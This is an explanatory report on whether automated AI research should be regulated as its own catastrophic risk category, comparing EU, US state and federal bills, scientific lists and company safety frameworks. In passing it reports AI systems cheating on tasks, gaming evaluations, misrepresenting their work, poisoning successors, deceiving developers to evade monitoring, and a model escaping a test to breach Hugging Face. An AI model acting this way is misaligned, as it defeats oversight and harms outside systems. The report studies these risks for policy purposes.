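# Should automated AI research be regulated as a catastrophic risk category of its own?

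## What automated AI research is and what a risk category does

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. It ranges from a programmer using a chatbot to draft a few lines of code to a company using AI systems to run the whole research process. Governments and AI developers already keep lists of the catastrophic harms they most want to prevent, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them. The question is whether regulators should list automated AI research as a separate category with its own duties, deal with it some other way, or leave it alone.

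The worry dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He concluded that "the intelligence of man would be left far behind" (quoted in Salvaggio 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). For decades the idea stayed mostly with philosophers and futurists. As late as August 2025, around the launch of GPT-5, Ege Erdil, co-founder of a start-up that wants to automate software engineering, told a reporter for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that AI models were very far from doing even fairly simple programming tasks on their own.

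That judgement was soon out of date. In November 2026 METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was improving its models about twice as fast as before, in large part because of help from AI. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for a doubling of progress through AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A week later OpenAI published an assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that describes Astra as the first model the company has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Governments can see little of the work behind such announcements.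 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by 22 researchers, some of them at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that current reporting rules either cover this work inadequately or do not specify what companies must report about it.

### Which parts of the work AI systems do

Six kinds of work go into a new AI model. Researchers think of ways to improve it, write the code, run small experiments to see which ideas work, carry out the long and expensive training run, evaluate the result, and decide what to try next. AI systems now help with the first five, though much more with some than with others.

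Automation has gone furthest in coding. By Anthropic's own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. But the value of code is harder to measure than its quantity, and Anthropic cautioned that its output figures probably overstate the true gain, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*.

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, also run experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them an unsolved problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had made modest progress in roughly a week. Business Standard reports that the agents came close to solving the problem over 800 cumulative hours. That is about ten times the hours two people work in an ordinary week, so the result is better evidence of what agents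 can do with a lot of time on a problem people chose for them than of superior skill per hour.

AI's record with research ideas is patchier. The *Technical primer* on how AI is used to build AI, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects. Chan and colleagues point to an automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's bar for acceptance is lower than that of the conference itself.

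Training and evaluation lie somewhere in between. A system named A-Evolve-Training put a language model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) through four rounds of training, changing its approach based on each round. The model's test scores rose slightly, according to UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement*. The same article reports the Chinese researchers' warning that an AI system can raise its scores by exploiting weaknesses in the tests, without becoming more capable. An AI system that does both the training and the evaluation would have plenty of opportunity to do this.

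People still handle the last stage, which AISI describes as setting research priorities and judging which ideas and results to pursue. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the think tank RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development is consistent with this finding, because by "leads" the company means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Supervision is useful because, as Chan and colleagues note, today's systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

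### Partial automation, full automation and an intelligence explosion

All of this is partial automation, in which AI systems do some of the research and people do the rest. In full automation, which nobody has publicly shown, AI systems would run the whole process, including choosing what to study, without needing human researchers.

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others apply it only to a process that runs without people. AISI uses the narrow sense. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that a kind of recursive self-improvement has gone on for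 years, because programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A law against "recursive self-improvement" would therefore cover much of the industry's ordinary practice if it used the broad meaning, but nothing known to exist if it used the narrow one.

An intelligence explosion is an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Automated research is its supposed cause, but AI research can be automated without causing an explosion.

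Anthropic is the best-documented case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Human researchers remained in control throughout and used AI mostly as an assistant. Making about two years of progress in one year is a large change for a partly automated company, but it is well short of making years of progress in months.

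The figure is uncertain. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Chan and colleagues, writing in September before METR's assessment appeared, judged that the gains were not yet large enough to set off an intelligence explosion but were probably approaching that point.

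Faster research work need not produce an explosion. Suppose a new model takes one month of coding and three months of training. If AI systems cut the coding to a day, the project shrinks from four months to just over three, and further improvements in coding can save little more. Chan and colleagues say that training runs can currently take three months or longer. They also mention ways around this delay, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but say it is unclear how far these can go. Even full automation might not bring an explosion if good ideas became harder to find or computing power ran short.

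### Hazards, risk factors and thresholds

The dispute over categories depends on a few risk management terms, which we can explain using the example of a can of petrol in a garage.

Petrol is a hazard, a source of harm that can itself lead to damage if a spark ignites it. A strong wind is a risk factor, which makes harm from other sources worse, sooner or more likely. Some writers call this a "multiplier" or "amplifier". Wind can't burn anything by itself, but it drives flames from a burning garage to the house next door and leaves the fire brigade less time. Fire is the risk domain, the named kind of harm that a fire code exists to prevent. A threshold is a line in that code, such as the number of litres above which the owner must move the petrol to a ventilated store.

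A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack unaided, that triggers safeguards or other duties. A general threshold is based on the computing power used in training, the model's overall capability or the developer's size, whatever the particular harm. It is like a fire code rule that covers every building above a certain floor area, whether or not it stores petrol.

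Automated AI research could make other risks worse. AISI warns that it could speed up the development of capabilities for cyberattack or biological misuse, and outpace efforts to measure those capabilities and test safeguards. Research agents could also be a source of risk themselves. Sarma and colleagues point out that these agents have insider access to a developer's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems. Chan and colleagues add that a misaligned AI system, one with aims its developers did not intend, might "poison" its successors without any outside attacker. Much of the disagreement is over whether harms like these belong to automated research or to the existing domains of cyberattack and loss of control.

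The comparison is limited because a company can slow its automated research, whereas a fire service cannot control the wind and can only tighten the rules on bonfires when it blows. Deciding that something is a risk factor therefore does not settle whether to regulate it directly.

### What a place on the list changes

Listing a risk category has no effect unless duties come with it. OpenAI's handling of cyber risk shows the usual sequence, although the rules are the company's own and not a regulator's. OpenAI tested its model Astra for the ability to attack computer systems. *Path to Astra* concludes that the model, if suitably equipped, could find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to break into many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. That put Astra over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold, which made stronger safeguards a requirement. When a regulator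 lists a risk domain, the steps can be much the same, but the developer no longer decides alone whether to take them.

Transferred to automated AI research, the duties would look something like the options that Chan and colleagues set out:

- To assess the risk, a company would measure the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the pace at which its algorithms become more efficient.
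- Thresholds would pick out the companies whose systems are at the frontier of research ability, or above some fixed level of it.
- Safeguards could include close monitoring of the automated research and, for some systems, networks cut off from the internet.
- Reports to governments and independent auditors would cover these measurements, the oversight arrangements and any incidents.
- In the extreme case, an authority could pause particular research workloads in a data centre.

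Nearly all of this concerns internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. A duty that begins at release would come too late for a model that has already been used for months to help build its successor.

Reporting duties would also affect who sees the evidence. Anthropic voluntarily invited METR in but kept the right to redact. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. A regulator might well accept that reason for keeping the evidence from the public, but would still be able to read it.

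### Three strengths of a distinct category

A distinct category is a separate entry for automated AI research in a list of regulated catastrophic risks, with duties attached. These duties come in three strengths, so people who favour a distinct category may want very different things.

Under the weakest kind of risk category, the developer only has to assess a named risk and write down what it finds. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a section of this kind, which METR checked in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high.

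A stronger measure is a threshold that makes specific protections compulsory once a model or a company reaches a set level of automated research, even if the model is harmless in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) takes this form, listing AI self-improvement as a tracked category with its own tests, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and cybersecurity.

The strongest version limits or prohibits some kinds of automated research, allowing them only up to a certain scale, only with a licence, or not at all. A Chinese proposal in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026) covers the whole range in five levels. Ordinary research assistance would face no extra restrictions. Systems that optimise towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and keep logs, and systems that form their own hypotheses would face limits on resources and compulsory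 outside tests. Systems that do most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audits. The top level would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement.

Support for one strength does not imply support for the others. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee in a personal capacity, calls for laws that keep humans in actual control of AI development but objects to policies that treat the use of AI to improve AI as a disease.

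### The four positions

Four answers to the question are in circulation:

- Regulators should make automated AI research a distinct category, beside biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control.
- Regulators should treat it as a risk factor and handle it through the rules for those other domains, together with general thresholds.
- There should be no special rule for it.
- Governments should monitor it now, and decide on a category once they have better evidence.

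## How laws, bills and scientific reports classify it

Some lists of AI risks include automated AI research as a risk in its own right. Others mention it as an ability to consider when assessing another risk, such as loss of control, and many leave it out.

Suppose a company finds that its new model can do most of the work of its research engineers but can't help anyone build a weapon or break into a computer network. If the law names automated research as a risk, the company has duties immediately. If the law treats it only as an ability to consider when assessing other risks, the company must ask whether it makes any of them more dangerous, and may conclude that it doesn't. If the law leaves it out, the company doesn't have to do anything about it until the model threatens a harm that the law lists.

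### Europe took it off the list

The European Union came close to making automated AI research a distinct category. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice explains how to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the Act.

The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. One was the automated use of models for AI research and development. The final version, from July 2025, lists only four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

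The code still mentions automated research, but less prominently. An appendix on the sources of risk lists the capability "to automate AI research and development" among other model capabilities, such as long-term planning, tool use and evading human oversight. The code's description of loss of control also includes models that create or improve other models on their own as one way people could lose control.

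The company in the example would therefore have to assess loss of control, as every signatory must, and its model's research ability would be part of the evidence. It would also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. It could decide that automated research was one of them, but the code doesn't require it to. The first draft would have required the company to treat automated research as a systemic risk.

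In its voluntary Hiroshima code of conduct of October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, had instead asked developers to pay attention to a list of risks, including models copying themselves or "training other models". The EU repeated this phrase in the AI Act's preamble, which explains the law's purpose but imposes no duties. The phrase leaves out the coding and experiments that make up most of today's automation of AI research.

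### American laws start from the harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the model for most American legislation on the subject. It applies to frontier models, which are those trained with the most computing power. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of one of three kinds:

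- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition does not include automated AI research, which is unsurprising because faster research is not an incident and does not injure anyone by itself. If research agents escaped from a company's network and shut down a hospital's computers, the law would cover the escape and the attack, whether or not the agents had been doing AI research at the time.

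SB 53 lets developers add automated research themselves but doesn't require them to. According to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, the law requires large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that includes thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". A developer that considers automated research one of these capabilities can set a threshold for it in its framework, and California can then hold the developer to that threshold.

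Earlier state bills dealt more explicitly with models that help build other models. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to test whether a model could help create another powerful model in a way that might cause critical harm. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, had a similar requirement. Both bills treated the building of new models as a route to other harms. California's SB 53 has no such requirement, and New York has since moved its law closer to California's. A later New York State Senate text begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as California's. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

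Illinois followed in 2026, when its legislature passed SB 315 shortly before the first federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "closely related", so Illinois probably also leaves automated research out of its definition.

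### The FRONTIER Act, before and after

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, with the same casualty and dollar thresholds and nearly the same three kinds of incident. It adds cyber weapons to the first kind. The third kind, a model "evading control of such developer or a user", comes closest to automated research.

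The bill also excludes any loss in share value from property damage. If one company's automated research left its rivals far behind and cut their stock market value by billions, that would not be a catastrophe under the bill.

Even so, the bill would give the government a good deal of power over automated research, because many of its rules would apply regardless of what a model is for. It would cover any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would face stricter duties, and those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would face the strictest. The largest companies would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to check how well they control catastrophic risk.

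The rules would also require a large developer to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and to report catastrophic risks from internal use. It would have to report some events before anyone was hurt, such as losing control of a model, or a model deceiving the developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These duties would cover a research agent that sabotaged the company's checks on its work.

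Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model in an emergency. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and would require a written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it. Renewal would require a fresh finding. The Secretary could therefore stop a company's automated research because the model was about to escape, but not merely because the research was going too fast.

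The first version of the bill would also have made it harder for states to fill the gap, because it barred them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban would probably have covered a state law that added automated research to the state's own list and required reports and audits for it.

Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. An outline she released on 19 November would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models "with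 little human involvement".

That would change how automated research is classified. It is absent now, but specific duties would apply to it even if the definition of catastrophic risk stayed the same. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so the details are still missing. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him.

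### Bills that single it out

Three other House proposals deal directly with automated AI research. One would make companies report it, one would have the government measure it, and one would ban its most advanced form.

No American bill comes closer to treating automated AI research as a distinct category than the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in June. It would require developers to tell the Secretary of Commerce within seven days about several kinds of events or abilities, including evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" the research, development, evaluation, engineering or improvement of advanced AI systems. This ability has its own entry in the list, between offensive cyber capabilities and help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

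The Secretary would also use this list to set the thresholds for which models the law covers, giving "particular weight" to whether a model can do any of the things on it. The developer of the model in the example could therefore fall under the law because of the model's research ability alone, even though the model is harmless in biology and cybersecurity.

The entry applies only if the model has shown the ability "when unprompted" and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the consequences for national security or public safety could be serious. The entries for cyber capabilities and weapons also require a serious risk, but neither requires the model to act unprompted. Since researchers normally tell their models what to work on, the "unprompted" condition could exclude the most ordinary cases of automated research.

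A report would also have limited consequences. The Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there were an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm. A company that failed to report could face fines of up to $2 million a day. But the government could not use the reported information to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting rules or respond to a risk to the public. This is close to the weakest of the three strengths of a distinct category, because the company would have to tell the government what it had found but would not have to add safeguards or slow down.

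The measuring bill is milder still. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026), which the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Pat Harrigan introduced in August, concerns the tests that a federal standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, carries out on new models before release. These tests take place under agreements with the developers. The bill would forbid the agency to sign such an agreement unless two things were in it:

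- The developer would have to disclose, on request, how far it used AI systems in the research behind the new model. This could include figures that the company already keeps and an estimate of how much of the work no human had reviewed.
- The agency would have to test whether the new model can "autonomously facilitate or conduct research" on AI systems or their development.

The agency would also track trends in this ability, which the bill says might contribute to scientific breakthroughs. The word "risk" does not appear in the text. But the press release from Rep. George Whitesides' office, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, argues that small glitches could grow into major security risks once machines train machines, and that Washington is "essentially flying blind" on how quickly this is happening. So the sponsors see a danger, but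 their bill treats automated research as something to measure. In a separate press release, Harrigan's office said that taking part in the tests would remain voluntary and that the bill would create no new regulatory mandates, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news service. A developer that didn't want to disclose anything could therefore decline the tests.

The third proposal, at the opposite extreme, is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced in late September. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), it would ban models that "recursively self-improve", as well as models that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. That agency would license the training and deployment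 of models and place independent auditors inside every leading AI company. Employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties. Stan worked from CNBC's report of a summary and had not seen a bill.

How much this would ban depends on what "recursively self-improve" means. Khanna has described the target as AI that people no longer train because it can train itself. He also acknowledged that this is "something we don't have the capability to do right now", according to IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*. He evidently means full or nearly full automation. On that reading, the company in the example could continue as long as people still ran the training.

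Khanna's reason for the ban is mainly loss of control, a domain that nearly every law already lists. California's law defines the harm and directs companies to prevent it, while Khanna would forbid an activity that he thinks leads to the harm. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September would permanently ban systems that surpass human intelligence or can resist being shut down, and would pause advanced AI development until a new agency has written safety rules. That ban would depend on what a system can do, regardless of whether people or other AI systems built it.

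### Where the federal bills stand

None of these proposals is law. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its science committee on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the various AI bills could be combined for a full House vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 2 December, Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

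The AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on 25 June, as LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the monitoring bill (H.R. 10180) as introduced. Khanna's proposal was only a summary when he announced it.

Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. They may find it easier next time, because Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November and two of the sponsors, Whitesides and Moran, now help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety with more than two dozen members. But the president's party has favoured voluntary measures. In September House Speaker Mike Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be "voluntary", as Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro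 Bill to Ban Recursive AI* reports.

Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down powerful AI systems. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would apparently not cover a model that a company kept to itself and used only to build the next one.

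### Scientific lists

Scientific reports mostly do not list automated AI research as a separate risk either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts loss of control under malfunctions and has no entry for automated AI research. Instead, its discussion of future progress includes automated AI research as one reason why AI capabilities might improve much faster than they do now. This fits the report's method of separating what AI can do from the harm that may follow.

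Researchers who list dangerous capabilities are more likely to include automated AI research. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists nine abilities that developers should test for, including "AI development", cyber-offence, deception and weapons acquisition. "AI development" here means that a model could build new AI systems with dangerous abilities, or make people who build such systems much more productive. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that collects risks from many earlier lists, has seven broad domains and includes "AI development" as one example in a subdomain on dangerous capabilities.

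*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, is one of the best-known early lists. Its four categories are malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. It groups risks by cause rather than by kind of weapon or ability, so automated research can fall under several categories. A company might automate its research to win a race, do so carelessly because of a poor safety culture, and end up with a rogue AI. This chain of events can be described without a fifth category, but anyone who used the list to write a law would have to decide which link to regulate.

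China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 with the support of the country's internet regulator, has no separate entry for automated AI research. The framework groups risks by whether they come from the technology itself, its use, or the wider effects of that use. The closest risk it lists is that AI might gain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. In a statement from a March 2024 meeting in Beijing, they and Western colleagues proposed red lines for AI, including one that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The other red lines concerned harms such as weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, so the statement put self-improvement on the same level as the usual risk domains.

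The fullest account of automated research as a risk factor comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, describe two ways in which it could do harm. It could bring forward risks that would otherwise arrive later, and it could reduce human oversight, which might make existing risks worse or create new ones. They then apply these to three dangers:

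- AI systems might gain abilities that help attackers before anyone can prepare a defence. A new virus is harder to "patch" than a piece of software.
- Developers' methods of monitoring and control might fall further behind what their models can do, which would make loss of control more likely.
- A company might keep much better models for itself than it sells to the public, and use the difference to gain economic or political power.

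California's law and the FRONTIER Act at least partly cover catastrophic incidents from the first two dangers, but neither has a category for the third, concentration of power. Fist and colleagues call this third danger speculative and say the evidence on all three is hard to evaluate.

They treat automated research as a driver of other risks but still want rules aimed at it. They propose that the government identify which automated research activities could pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Crossing a threshold would give a company an incentive to move people and computing power into safety research or new uses for existing AI. They also want Congress to require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research.

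### The pattern

| Text | Status in early December 2026 | Place of automated AI research | Deciding words or nearest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Final since July 2025, voluntary | Capability to consider | "to automate AI research and development" |
| California SB 53 | In force | Absent, though developers may add it | "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Apparently absent | Opens its definition as California does |
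| Illinois SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Probably absent | "closely related" to the two laws above |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | Absent | "evading control of such developer" |
| FRONTIER Act, rewritten | Outline only | Named, with disclosure and audits | Recursive self-improvement "with little human involvement" |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced, sent to committee | Named, with reporting | "materially accelerate or automate" |
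| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced | Capability to measure | "autonomously facilitate or conduct research" |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Announced in September | Named, with a temporary ban | "recursively self-improve" |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Voluntary since October 2023 | Named, but narrowly | "training other models" |
| International AI Safety Report 2026 | Published | No risk entry | A possible cause of faster progress |
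| China's Framework 2.0 | Published in September 2025, not binding | Absent | Loss of control |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Published | Example of a dangerous capability | "AI development" |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | Published in 2023 | Absent | AI races and rogue AIs |

More binding texts are less likely to name automated AI research. State laws define catastrophe by its victims and its cost, so they cover little that only makes a catastrophe more likely or brings it sooner. The texts that do name automated AI research are either voluntary or proposals that Congress has not adopted. The proposals tend to impose either very light or very heavy duties. Moran's would require a report and Khanna's would impose a ban, while only the rewritten FRONTIER Act, with its audits, seems to fall in between.

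Between 2024 and early 2026, legislators and officials in Brussels, California and New York removed explicit references to AI building AI from their drafts or made them less prominent. But since June 2026, members of Congress have been putting such references back into drafts.

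## How AI developers classify it in their safety frameworks

Several of the largest AI companies already list automated AI research among the catastrophic risks in their safety frameworks. These published policies state which severe risks a developer tracks and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The three risks they cover most often are biological weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research.

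Five of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and the start-up Magic, had a separate entry for automated research. Microsoft put it in a broader category called "advanced autonomy". Meta considered it only as an ability that could make a model more dangerous in other ways. xAI and the South Korean company Naver listed loss of control instead, and Cohere, G42 and Nvidia had no entry for automated research or loss of control.

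OpenAI has tracked automated research separately since April 2025 and publishes test results with its major models, so a company can evidently do this. It is less clear how much listing automated research as a separate category commits a company to do.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines AI self-improvement as a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the model itself. Like the other tracked categories, AI self-improvement has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold.

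A model reaches High in self-improvement when it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher there a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches Critical when it can fully automate AI research. As a sign of that, OpenAI would accept either an AI research scientist with superhuman ability or a model that, for several months, brings about improvements as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time they would have taken in 2024. OpenAI's example is a new generation in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks per generation in 2024.

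At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. At High, the only safeguard it lists for self-improvement is a set of stronger security controls. A model rated High in biology or cybersecurity already needs those controls, so a High rating in self-improvement as well adds no safeguards. OpenAI presents High as a milestone by which it should have made significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at Critical.

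OpenAI's handling of cybersecurity risk gives a hint of how firm the halt would be, because the framework has nearly the same clause for a model that reaches Critical in cybersecurity. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical cyber threshold. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for about two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. The company also required constant monitoring during some training of its most capable models, which increases the computing power used by roughly 20%.

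On 3 September OpenAI released Astra with a Critical rating and stronger safeguards. These steps took time and money, but the halt that comes with the rating lasts only until OpenAI has written a standard and decided that it meets that standard. A Critical rating in self-improvement would probably work the same way.

### Replacing a researcher or speeding up progress

Other companies measure different things. The table sets OpenAI's thresholds beside those that METR recorded in December 2025.

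| Developer and level | Yardstick | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A mid-career engineer as assistant to every researcher | Stronger security controls |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation, shown by superhuman research ability or a fivefold pace for several months | A halt until Critical safeguards exist |
| Anthropic (version 2.2), AI R&D-4 | An entry-level, remote-only researcher replaced | Upgraded safeguards |
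| Anthropic (version 2.2), AI R&D-5 | "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling" | Upgraded safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Mitigation measures |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | Any Google team working on AI capabilities replaced, at similar cost | Mitigation measures |
| Amazon, Critical | Human researchers replaced and the building of dangerous frontier models fully automated | "appropriate safeguards" |
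| Microsoft, High | Several days of general work done alone, or nearly all coding at expert level | A decision on mitigations and release |
| Microsoft, Critical | The whole research process automated at a fraction of the labour cost | A decision on mitigations and release |
| Meta | No threshold for research | Counted when assessing other risks |
| xAI | No threshold for research | Tests for loss of control |

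These frameworks would classify the same model differently. OpenAI's would probably give a High rating to the model in the earlier example, which can do most of a company's research engineering. So would Microsoft's, if the work were mostly coding. The model would not yet reach Google's automation level or Amazon's threshold, because it replaces engineers but not whole teams of researchers. Meta's and xAI's frameworks had no research threshold.

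Meta's evaluations treat automated research as an "enabling capability". If a model could do research that made it better at designing pathogens, Meta would count that in its assessment of biological risk. xAI's rules are less relevant to automated research. Their one numerical condition for loss of control was that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK, which doesn't measure research ability.

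METR found conditions for halting a model's release in Amazon's framework but none for halting its development. Halting release may be enough for biological weapons, where much of the danger comes from public use of the model, but a model that builds other models can do so inside the company without being released.

Anthropic has since replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3. In November, the company reported a doubling of progress, which quantifies the acceleration that version 2.2 described only as "dramatic".

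Defining the threshold as a doubling of progress makes it clearer but not necessarily easier to apply. A company can test in advance whether a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, but it can't observe a doubling of progress until it has happened. It must then work out how much of the progress came from AI and how much from extra chips or staff. Google's acceleration level has the same problem because it applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up AI development.

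Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is also much lower than OpenAI's, a fivefold increase. METR estimates that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to Anthropic's threshold but far from OpenAI's. However, the companies measure from different starting points. OpenAI counts from 2024, so any speed-up in 2025 would bring it closer to its threshold.

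### Why companies list it separately

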